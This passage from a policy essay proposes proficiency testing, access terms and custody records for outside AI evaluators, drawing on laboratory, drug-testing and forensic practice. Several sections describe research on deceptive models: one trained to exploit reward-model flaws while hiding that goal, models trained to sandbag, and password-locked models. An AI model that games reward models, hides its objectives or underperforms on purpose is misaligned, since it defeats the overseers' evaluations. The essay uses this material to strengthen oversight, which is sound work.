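Here x is the evaluator's result, and σ, the "standard deviation for proficiency assessment", reflects how much error is tolerable. Thompson and colleagues want the organiser to choose σ according to how people will use the results, regardless of how much the participants' results differ. An uncertainty of 10% is probably good enough for many environmental measurements but far too large for pricing a shipment of scrap that contains gold. In this example, the regulator has set σ at 3 percentage points.

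An evaluator that reports 70% gets z = 8/3, or 2.7, and one that reports 52% gets z = −10/3, or −3.3. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. A score beyond ±2 is a warning, and a score at or beyond ±3 calls for corrective action, according to Eurachem's leaflet for laboratories, *Understanding PT performance assessment*. The evaluator that reported 70% should therefore look into possible causes, and the one that reported 52% has to find and fix the fault.

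A single warning is weak evidence that an evaluator is incompetent. If all ten evaluators were competent and their errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points, about 37% of rounds would still produce at least one warning, and about 3% would produce at least one score that required action.

A single round also often misses a moderate, steady error. An evaluator whose results run four points too high would have an average z of 1.3 and would usually pass. If its scores varied by about one unit of z from round to round, its average after five rounds would be three standard errors above zero, which would be hard to attribute to luck.

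The effect of task choice depends on the design. If every evaluator drew its own 500 tasks from a larger pool and tried each once, the sampling error would be √(0.62 × 0.38 / 500), or 2.2 points. That would account for about half of the variance allowed by σ = 3, even if no evaluator made a mistake.

If all evaluators use the same 500 tasks and the assigned value refers to those tasks, an unusually hard selection lowers all the scores together and doesn't affect z. The remaining chance variation comes from the model, which may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. For example, suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each task in 65% of the set and a 10% chance of solving each of the rest, so that it averages 62%. Chance would then move an evaluator's score by about 1.3 points with one attempt per task and 0.6 points with five. The 2.2-point figure applies again when predicting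 how the model would do on other tasks.

The assigned value is also uncertain. Suppose the organiser calculates it from the ten results, using a method that gives extreme results less weight, and the value's standard uncertainty is 1.2 points. Eurachem recommends including this uncertainty in the score if it exceeds 0.3σ, which is 0.9 here. The adjusted score, z′, divides by √(3² + 1.2²), or 3.2, instead of 3. The two outlying evaluators then get 2.5 and −3.1, so the verdicts don't change.

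### Rules against comparing notes

A proficiency test is useful only if laboratories do their own work. American law is strict about this for laboratories that test patients' samples. *Proficiency Testing and PT Referral* (2024), a brochure from CMS, the federal agency that oversees these laboratories, explains the rules. For each test the law covers, an approved organiser sends the laboratory five samples, usually three times a year. To pass, a laboratory generally needs at least four correct results, or all five for blood groups. Late results score zero.

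A laboratory that fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, may have to stop offering the test. It can resume after correcting the cause and passing two consecutive rounds. CMS also tells laboratories that fail a round to review patients' results from the same period. An AI evaluator with a z-score of −3.3 should similarly recheck the reports it issued since its last satisfactory round.

Laboratories may not send a proficiency sample to another laboratory, even if they would normally send a patient's sample there for a second test. Nor may they discuss their results with another laboratory before the deadline. A laboratory that receives someone else's proficiency sample must leave it untested and report the sender. Penalties include fines and loss of the laboratory's certificate. The director can also be barred from running a laboratory for two years, and the owner from owning one.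 Until 2012 the law required the agency to revoke the certificate for any intentional referral, even when staff had simply followed their routine for patients' samples. Congress then gave the agency discretion.

AI evaluators could copy a result even more easily, since nobody has to post a sample. The organiser could discourage this by secretly preparing two versions of the model, one with an assigned value of 62% and the other 50%. An evaluator that had the weaker version and copied a score of 62% would get z = 4. To stop evaluators from finding out who had which version by comparing hashes, the organiser would need to make a trivial change to every copy, then check that these changes hadn't affected the scores. Thompson and colleagues suggest a similar precaution for chemistry, in which the organiser announces that a round may occasionally contain more than one material.

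### Samples disguised as ordinary work

CMS requires laboratories to treat proficiency samples like patients' samples, with the same staff, equipment and number of repeats. This is hard to enforce. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that analysts feel pressure to excel in the tests because customers and accreditation assessors see the scores. They also acknowledge that organisers mostly can't detect or prevent special treatment of the samples. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes laboratories that test a proficiency sample several times and report the average, although they normally test only once. It also mentions anecdotal evidence that some laboratories stop other work and recalibrate their instruments for the test.

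An AI evaluator could improve its score in the same way. Suppose differences in setup normally add 2 points of uncertainty. If three of its teams each set up the test and the evaluator reported the average of their results, that uncertainty would fall to about 1.2 points, but only for the proficiency round.

Stronger evidence comes from drug testing. In 1985, researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control published a study of 13 laboratories that tested urine for 262 methadone treatment centres. The researchers sent the laboratories samples disguised as patients' urine. The share of barbiturate-containing samples in which a laboratory missed the drug ranged from 11% to 94%. The researchers concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew to be tests. The study is old and many of the laboratories performed poorly, so it can't show how large the difference would be today.

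Organisers call such disguised samples "blind". *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing* (Davis, Hawks and Blanke, 1988) describes a trial of open and blind samples at 50 volunteer commercial laboratories, held while officials were developing accreditation guidelines for drug-testing laboratories. Some samples contained drugs at levels typical of casual use, and others contained none. Federal agencies that test their own staff must now add blind samples to the real ones at a rate of at least 3%, up to 400 a year. About three-quarters of the blind samples contain no drugs. The Department of Transportation also required blind samples until it dropped the rule in 2018.

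Forensic scientists have also taken up blind testing. Ordinary proficiency tests don't resemble casework in their packaging or paperwork, and *Blind testing in firearms* warns that this may inflate accuracy. At the Houston Forensic Science Center, staff create mock cases and submit them alongside real ones in six sections, including toxicology, fingerprints and firearms. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) explains that this lets the centre test its whole quality system. The accreditation body still requires annual open tests.

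Disguising an entire AI evaluation would be difficult. An evaluator of frontier models has few clients and would notice if an unknown company submitted a powerful model. It might also recognise a familiar open model from its answers. A developer could help by supplying an altered snapshot during a real engagement, but someone would then have to stop the false result from reaching the public or a regulator.

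Blind checks on scoring would be much easier. An accreditation body could prepare transcripts with known verdicts and have the evaluator's quality manager slip them into the work of the people or programs that mark answers. At the 3% rate used in drug testing, a run of 2,500 transcripts would include 75 prepared ones. If the markers got 5% of verdicts wrong, the check would have a 98% chance of catching at least one error.

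### The firearms test with no matches

Proficiency tests can also be too easy. Collaborative Testing Services, a large American provider of forensic tests, usually reports error rates of 1% or less for firearms examiners. Scurich and Albright note that the company's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier. Examiners still cite their results in court as evidence of skill. An organiser that depended on fees from AI evaluators could face the same pressure.

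The results of the company's 2023 bullet test were very different. About 280 examiners compared four bullets with samples from a known gun, which had fired none of the four. One bullet was an easy case because it came from a different type of gun. For the other three, examiners wrongly reported a match in 19.2% of comparisons, gave an inconclusive answer in roughly half, and correctly eliminated the gun in only about a third.

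The professional association of firearms examiners investigated the mistakes and attributed them to the examiners' decisions. Some had assumed that at least one bullet must match. A colleague had checked one examiner's work and agreed with the wrong conclusion, but already knew what the examiner had decided.

Scurich and Albright place more of the blame on the test. Because the bullets varied from set to set, nobody can fully separate the examiners' skill from the quality of the marks they saw. The company also scored generously, counting "inconclusive" as correct partly because it was the most common answer, even though the organiser knew the bullets didn't match.

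The way CMS handles disagreement among laboratories could also mislead a regulator. If there is no consensus on a sample, the organiser doesn't grade it, and every laboratory receives an artificial score of 100%. Laboratories then have to check their accuracy by another method. A regulator would want an AI evaluator's report to show "not graded" instead of a perfect score, because disagreement may be the most important finding of the round.

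### Experiments with AI evaluators

The international network that published guidance for evaluators in July 2026 has tested models jointly since it began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In the first exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean staff tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, invented answers and ability in several languages. In the second, members tested two models in ten languages and compared human judgements of the answers with those of an AI grader. The third exercise, in July 2025, covered agents, with one part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and another on cybersecurity.

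In these exercises, several laboratories tested the same models, but there was no assigned value and participants received no z-scores. The exercises were meant to find where methods differed and bring them closer together. ISO/IEC 17043 allows for this kind of preliminary comparison when an organiser doesn't yet know enough to design the statistics. The network's later guidance also focuses on common methods, which UK AISI expects to make evaluations more comparable. A future organiser could use the differences between the institutes' results to choose a realistic σ.

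Anthropic came closer to a proficiency test with an "auditing game" that it published in March 2025. Researchers trained a model to exploit the supposed flaws of reward models, the automatic judges that score answers during training, in order to please them, and to keep this objective hidden. Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not.

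The organisers could mark the teams' answers against the truth because they had planted the objective themselves. However, four teams and one model aren't enough to rank evaluators or measure the value of access. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. The teams also knew that something was hidden in the model, much as the firearms examiners assumed that something had to match, so an evaluator that suspected every model would have done well.

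In an AISI exercise published in December 2025, a red team prepared five models and trained only some of them to underperform deliberately under certain conditions. A blue team tried to identify those models and couldn't do so reliably. Some methods brought out hidden ability, but they sometimes also improved the models that hadn't been trained to underperform, which made it look as if they had been.

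If the best available methods fail, a proficiency test can't separate good evaluators from bad ones. A qualifying test would also need many more than five models, because someone guessing by coin toss would get at least four of five right about 19% of the time. With 20 models, the chance of guessing at least 15 right falls to about 2%.

Another possible starting point is the AI Technology Evaluation, which NIST (2026) launched in July. Outside organisations provide unpublished datasets and tasks, and developers volunteer their models. NIST runs the models in a closed environment so that developers can't train on the test data. It then publishes the scores with their uncertainty. The programme began with three tests and results from a single model. NIST's *FAQs* list the test subjects as quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, and caution against expecting similar results on other tasks.

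The programme tests models, but NIST could also serve as a reference laboratory for evaluators. It would measure a model on secret tasks and compare its score with those of outside evaluators. The outside evaluators would need access to the tasks, which would weaken the secrecy the programme relies on. To avoid that, they could send their scaffolds and scoring programs to NIST, which would run them in the closed environment. This would test the evaluators' software but show little about how their staff handle a fault or a suspicious transcript.

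### What a reference model would need

Chemists check their methods with reference materials, which have known properties and are uniform and stable enough for the purpose. A reference model for AI would need weights that never change and that the organiser is free to distribute. An open model would be suitable, because a closed model's developer could alter or withdraw it. If the organiser stored the files and their hashes, it could repeat the round years later to settle a dispute.

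The organiser should also give the model a property that the participants don't know about. For example, the organiser could train the model to do badly unless the prompt contains a password, then measure its score with and without the password. Evaluators would try to bring out the hidden ability without the password. If the model scored 40% without the password and 62% with it, an evaluator that got it to score 60% would have recovered most of the difference.

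Training is less exact than adding a weighed amount of toxin to flour, so the organiser has to measure the result. Running each of the 500 tasks 20 times would reduce the chance variation in the model's score on those tasks to at most half a percentage point. The organiser would also need to check that the property remains after common changes, such as rounding the weights. Some models in each round should have no planted property, so that evaluators who report problems everywhere lose marks.

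The tasks need to be unpublished, because participants could otherwise tune their prompts on them or look up earlier results for the same base model. An open model with an artificial flaw might still be a poor substitute for the closed systems that regulators care about. A good score would show that an evaluator can find that kind of flaw, but flaws that arise naturally in training might be harder to find.

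### Leaks, unknown ceilings and shared software

Leaked tasks can't improve a model whose weights are frozen, but participants can tune their scaffolds on them, and the tasks are no longer suitable for testing later models. Retiring all 500 tasks after each round would be safest, but with three rounds a year the organiser would have to write and check 1,500 new ones annually. It could instead keep a large secret pool and give all participants the same fresh selection each round.

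A harder problem is that nobody knows the highest score a model could achieve. A jar of flour contains a fixed amount of toxin whether or not a laboratory finds it, while a model's score depends partly on the scaffold, the prompts and the token budget. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, states that the institute was far from being able to claim that its tests came close to a model's ceiling. In the running example, the z-score flags the evaluator that reported 70% whether it made a scoring error or found a better way to use the model.

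Chemists have a partial answer, because some of the quantities they measure also depend on the method. For these, Thompson and colleagues advise calculating the assigned value from results obtained with one clearly defined procedure. An AI organiser could similarly fix the prompts, scaffold and budget, and treat 62% as the correct result for that procedure. This would be a useful test of whether evaluators can follow a method accurately, but it would leave untested much of the skill regulators need from them when asking what an attacker could achieve.

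The organiser could test that skill in a separate round in which evaluators try to get the highest score they can. The assigned value would serve as a minimum. An evaluator that scored well below it would have missed something that others can do. An evaluator that scored above it would submit its transcripts so that the organiser could check for cheating and scoring errors. If the higher score held up, the organiser would raise the minimum for the next round with that model. The maximum score is unknown even for a password-locked model, because its score with the password is only the best the organiser managed to get.

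Shared software can make accurate evaluators look inaccurate. AISI writes its tests with Inspect, a free program it created for other evaluators to use as well. Common tools save work and make results easier to compare, but they can also spread the same error. Suppose seven of the ten evaluators use a program with a fault that makes 40 of the 500 tasks impossible, which lowers their scores from 62% to 54%. If the organiser takes the median as the assigned value, those seven get a z of 0, and the three that correctly measured 62% each get a warning at z = 2.7. Statistical methods that give less weight to outliers make this worse, because they discount the three correct results.

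The organiser can reduce this risk by asking participants which software and version they used and reporting the results separately for each, as ISO/IEC 17043 provides for different test methods. A consistent gap between two programs would then be a reason to look for the cause. The organiser should also set the assigned value without relying on the participants' software, for example by having people solve every task and mark a sample of transcripts by hand. If all ten evaluators used the same faulty program, this check would be the only part of the round that could reveal the error.

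## How access terms limit what an evaluator can vouch for

Even an evaluator with excellent proficiency scores can vouch only for what the developer lets it see, keep and publish. Hashing the weights, replaying sampled answers and comparing transcripts with server logs all require the developer's cooperation. The contract that the evaluator and developer sign before testing therefore determines much of what a report can establish.

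### Six kinds of access

An evaluator can use the public interface like any other customer, without negotiating access, and test the product people actually get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that a released product's safeguards can hide the model's full abilities, and that limits on the number of requests may leave too small a sample. The results also come too late to influence the release.

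With early interface access, the developer gives the evaluator an account before the model's release. It may also let the evaluator read the model's chain of thought, meaning its written reasoning. Some developers also supply a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse requests, and switch off the external filters. The evaluator can then estimate what a user could do after getting past the safeguards. But a helpful-only version may have been trained differently from the model on sale. If so, its hash will also differ, and only the developer can explain how the two versions are related.

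Evaluators can inspect more sensitive material under supervision on the developer's premises, for instance by reading documents in a locked room or watching staff hash a weight file. With access to weights or internals, evaluators can examine the numbers inside the model or train it further to bring out hidden abilities. Developers can offer some of this access through a remote interface without handing over the files. Embedded evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months, with accounts and equipment like those of its staff.

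The table shows the usual position, though a contract can improve or worsen any row.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator can check itself | What rests on the developer's word | Who holds the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Prompts, requested settings, tasks, scoring and its own list of runs | Snapshot and serving configuration | Evaluator has the transcripts, developer the server logs |
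| Early interface access | The same | The same, plus whether customers will get this snapshot | The same, unless the contract limits copying |
| Version with safeguards removed | The same, plus how the model answers when it doesn't refuse | Also which safeguards are off, and how this version relates to the released one | Both, though the developer may restrict dangerous transcripts |
| Supervised work on the premises | Whatever staff show it, such as a hash computed on the spot | Whether it saw everything relevant, and whether the machine it saw is the one that serves customers | Developer; the evaluator leaves with approved notes |
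| Weights or internals | With the files: snapshot and serving configuration too. Through a remote interface: internal activity, but not the file behind it | Training history, and whether customers will get these weights | Evaluator, if it runs the model; otherwise both |
| Embedded in the company | Checkpoints, internal records and staff accounts, compared with one another | Whether the records are complete, and anything the developer declines to show | Mostly the developer |

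An evaluator that holds the weight files knows which snapshot it tested, but under every access arrangement, evaluators rely on the developer to tell them which snapshot customers will get. Embedded evaluators see the most, but the records they read stay on the developer's machines, so they may control less evidence than any other kind of evaluator.

### Levels of access and levels of assurance

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Appropriate may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", but the Code doesn't specify what an evaluator should receive under each. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to fill this gap.

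| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Matching term in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read answers, sometimes with the reasoning | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internals, such as token probabilities or activations | Substantial | State of the art | A release with a significant jump in capability |
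| AL3 | White-box: full internals, including gradients and further training | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The information column covers training data, deployment settings, the developer's own test results and details of its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues treat length of access separately, with a range from no access before release to more than 20 working days. The match with the Code's terms is their own interpretation, and they note that the Code's standards may change.

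For chain of custody, information matters at least as much as depth of access. An evaluator could study gradients through a remote interface and still have to take the developer's word for which snapshot it was studying. A signed statement identifying the snapshot would take the developer very little effort, even at AL1.

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions. At AAL-1, which they recommend as the starting point for all frontier developers, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly draw conclusions about one system. At AAL-2, the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-3, auditors would make even fewer assumptions, and at AAL-4 they could rule out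 significant deception by the company, but neither level is feasible yet.

A well-documented 62% result from black-box access would presumably count as AAL-1. More access would not automatically raise the level, because an evaluator working at the company's offices can still copy its key figures from a company spreadsheet.

### Terms that break the chain

A contract may give the evaluator an early snapshot of the model but no right to test the released version. The 62% score then applies to a model that customers might never use. The simplest remedy is a right to a short retest. If the evaluator ran each of the 500 tasks once on the released version, at a fifth of the original cost, a difference of more than about five points from the first score would be hard to attribute to chance. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want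 the findings to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

Apollo Research argues that testing only the final snapshot could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where staff use it. Test scores can't show how complete that monitoring is, whichever snapshot they come from.

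Short access windows force evaluators to test less thoroughly. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Suppose each attempt in the running example takes two hours and the developer allows 20 at a time. All 2,500 attempts would take more than ten days. In five days the evaluator could finish about 1,200, with no time to repeat any spoiled by a broken scaffold. It would have to drop tasks or trials, and should state which in the report. Developers have a reason to resist longer windows, since their staff must support the evaluator and a longer evaluation can delay a release.

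Limits on logging do more lasting damage. If the contract requires the evaluator to delete transcripts when its account closes, nobody can regrade the answers or check for cheating afterwards. METR's reviewers could revise their first estimate for GPT-5.4 only because they could examine its successful attempts. A ban on publishing transcripts is much less harmful, because the evaluator can still keep and recheck them.

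Confidentiality agreements can also restrict what an evaluator may repeat from conversations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This seems fair, because it keeps an offhand remark from being treated as a company position and still lets readers learn about a refusal.

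Developers usually review a report before publication. This is useful if they can only correct factual errors, but a veto is far more serious. If a developer commissioned ten evaluations and blocked the three worst, readers would see the other seven without knowing that any were missing. Anthropic could block publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact any part of it. It did neither, and the METR reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback. But their evidence was narrow because they worked solely from the company's internal version of the Risk Report.

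Redaction does the least harm when readers know where and why it happened. In a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) describes five redactions, each marked with a footnote. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR read the redacted passages and checked these reasons. It thought one of the four was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property, and that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk.

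Some gaps in an evaluation report don't come from the contract. METR's report on GPT-5 did not specify which variant METR had tested. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, later told a reader that it was "gpt-5-thinking" and agreed that the report should have specified this. The report's redactions covered other material, including some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and Sato said none affected METR's conclusions.

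### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Redaction was much heavier in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much faster Anthropic is improving its models and how much of the change is due to AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

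Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, so it worked from scores that Anthropic gave it. It could compare those scores with other records and with what staff said, but scores supplied by the developer are a different kind of evidence from the 2,500 transcripts in the running example, which the evaluator produces itself.

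Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. Other versions of the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well.

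METR could publish its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The terms allowed METR to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR provided a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one without seeing that evidence.

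Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and noted that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

This is a better reason than ordinary trade secrecy, because a leak could speed up the process that worries METR. It is also convenient for a company competing with those developers, and outsiders can't tell how much each consideration mattered.

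Liam Byrne, who chairs the business and science committee in the British House of Commons, then asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused in a letter of 4 December to supply either the unredacted report or the missing information (White, 2026). She accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. She also said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

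Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a case against publishing the material doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that has to judge the risks. That seems right in principle, though Anthropic could reasonably ask who would read the copy and how the committee would store it. Anthropic's agreement with METR's conclusions doesn't remove the need to see the evidence, since both could be making the same mistake.

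METR's access did reveal something outsiders could not have found. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described AI's speed-up of the company's research as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and the company considered a figure above two plausible. Brinsa writes that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

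A regulator can treat METR's estimate as a competent reader's informed opinion, but the regulator can't repeat the analysis or give the evidence to a second expert. A court could do both with a sealed urine sample.

### Embedded evaluators

Embedding has become common very recently. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In September several company leaders called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. More than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations then signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with five conditions:

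1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control.
2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak promptly to the company's board and publish their evidence, after a time-limited redaction process that protects only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
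4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that survives them.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees who do comparable work, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Anthropic's reason for the November redactions might fit the exception for intellectual property. But the signatories want evaluators to publish evidence as well as findings, and most of METR's best evidence is missing. An expiry date would suit this kind of secret, because a research shortcut loses its commercial value once rivals have found it.

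Three weeks before that assessment came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators should see the material and share reasoned conclusions. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that six METR staff have nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

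On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that give the four assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but argues that the access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. METR, for example, is to set its own priorities when it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, but only within that run and the agreed access. This matters for custody because an evaluator that receives a selection of records, and can't browse the rest, may never know that a file is missing.

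Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) considers how to make the results of this access useful. A regulator can inspect a transcript, a calculation or a list of the documents an evaluator read, but not the evaluator's eleven weeks in an office. Cotra argues for publishing the evidence itself, because nobody can develop safety standards from judgements whose basis is hidden. Publication matters for METR's estimate, for example, because other researchers might interpret the data behind it differently. To check a count of solved tasks, a regulator could probably use the sealed transcripts without a public release.

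### Government testers

A minister told the House of Commons on 3 December that the UK government's AI Security Institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). The institute also plans to publish details of new international technical standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami.

In the United States, CAISI has 2026 agreements with developers, and Executive Order 14409 sets a 30-day window for government testing. The framework under the order is unpublished, so an outside reader can't learn from it whether the tested snapshot must match the released one, who keeps the logs, or what the testers may disclose.

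A thirty-day window contains about 21 working days, which would fall just inside the longest time frame that Charnock and colleagues describe. But if the developer replaced the snapshot on day 20, the testers would have only ten days with the version that matters, and most of their transcripts would come from the earlier one. The custody record should therefore give the dates for each snapshot as well as for the whole window.

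Government testers can often handle classified or dangerous material that a private evaluator can't. But secrecy may stop them from showing their evidence to a regulator in another country, or even to another department of their own government. The recipient would get a conclusion without the record behind it, much as readers of METR's assessment did.

### The developers' case for limits

Each additional copy of a model's weights creates another opportunity for theft. Evaluators that work with several leading developers are attractive targets, and most are much smaller than the companies they test. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes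 the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

Evaluators also handle dangerous information. Someone with a helpful-only model could use it to plan a cyberattack, and notes on how to get past a safeguard would help criminals. Trade secrets can also leak. Charnock and colleagues point out that token probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and that an evaluator with several clients could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

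These are good reasons to control who sees weights, transcripts and training methods, but they do little to justify withholding a snapshot's hash or the date of a server change. A rival cannot learn anything useful about the weights from a hash of the weight file.

### Clean rooms and escrow

In a clean room, evaluators read sensitive material on the developer's premises, using its equipment. Charnock and colleagues list precautions already used in other industries, including escorts, personnel screening, accounts that expire automatically and logs of every file opened. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of the audit team might see the most sensitive documents, under a stricter confidentiality agreement. They also propose that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share directly, although someone would then have to check the summary.

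A clean room protects the developer, but the evaluator leaves without copies, so the developer could later alter a document or deny having shown it. The evaluator should be able to take away a signed list of the documents it read, with a hash of each. If a regulator later gained the power to inspect the documents, it could use the list to demand those exact files.

Logs can be held in escrow when neither the developer nor the evaluator wants the other to keep them. The evaluator encrypts each transcript as the attempt ends and sends it to an independent agent, which stores the files but can't read them. The developer, the evaluator and the regulator each hold one share of the decryption key, and any two shares can open the files. The regulator and evaluator could then investigate a suspicious result without the developer's consent, and losing one share wouldn't make the files unreadable.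 The developer and evaluator could also open the files together, but if the regulator held the hashes, it could detect any changes they made.

The agent could hold redacted evidence on the same terms. In Anthropic's case, an escrow agreement would have given Byrne's committee options to negotiate other than a yes or a no, such as letting one cleared expert read the deleted passages and report whether they support METR's estimate. This arrangement is weak because a developer has to agree to escrow before it knows the result, and it has little reason to do so unless a regulator requires it.

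### A joint record of what each side knows

A developer should sign for the snapshot, the serving configuration and any disabled safeguards before it learns the score, just as an employee taking a drug test initials the seals before the laboratory opens the bottle. If it signed afterwards, it could claim a problem with the snapshot only when it disliked the result. At the end, the developer and the evaluator both sign the hash of the complete manifest, so neither can replace part of it alone.

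The signatories don't have to agree about everything. If 40 attempts crashed and each side blames the other's software, the record can contain both explanations. A joint signature establishes who made each statement and when, so a regulator can hold that party to it, but the signature doesn't make the statement true.

The report can then mark each fact as observed by the evaluator or supplied by the developer. METR's reviews already take a step in this direction by telling readers about the non-public evidence they used. For its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) obtained extra evidence both in writing and in conversation, and it describes the process in an appendix. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) describes a private supplement that included some monitoring results and the questions from a staff survey. In the running example, the marked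 facts might look like this:

| Statement | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The model succeeded in 1,550 of 2,500 attempts | Observed | Transcripts and the evaluator's scoring |
| The developer had switched off the safeguards | Supplied, partly observed | Signed list of disabled filters; the model refused none of 50 test requests |
| The answers came from the snapshot with the registered hash | Supplied | Developer's signed statement |
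| Customers get the same snapshot | Supplied, with a consistent check | Signed statement; customers' answers match the baseline |
| The developer's own tests gave a similar score | Supplied, evidence withheld | A document the evaluator read but may not publish |
| The serving software didn't change during the run | Unconfirmed | The developer declined to sign |

Calculated figures need their own label. METR calculated the 1.9 in its Anthropic assessment from scores the company had supplied. If a report labeled such a figure "observed", readers would give it the same weight as the 1,550 successes, which the evaluator counted from its own transcripts.

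## Rules on who may evaluate, who pays and what follows a false report

A signature on a joint record deters lying only if the signer faces consequences for signing a false record. As of December 2026, the EU and some American states have rules on outside evaluation of AI models. Most bind the developer. The rules set loose requirements for who may evaluate, usually let the developer choose and pay the evaluator, and provide few penalties for an evaluator that files a false report.

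### European rules

Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to evaluate a model if the information it has demanded from the provider is insufficient to judge compliance. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. They don't need accreditation, but Article 68 requires them to have expertise in AI, to be independent of every AI provider, and to be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively.

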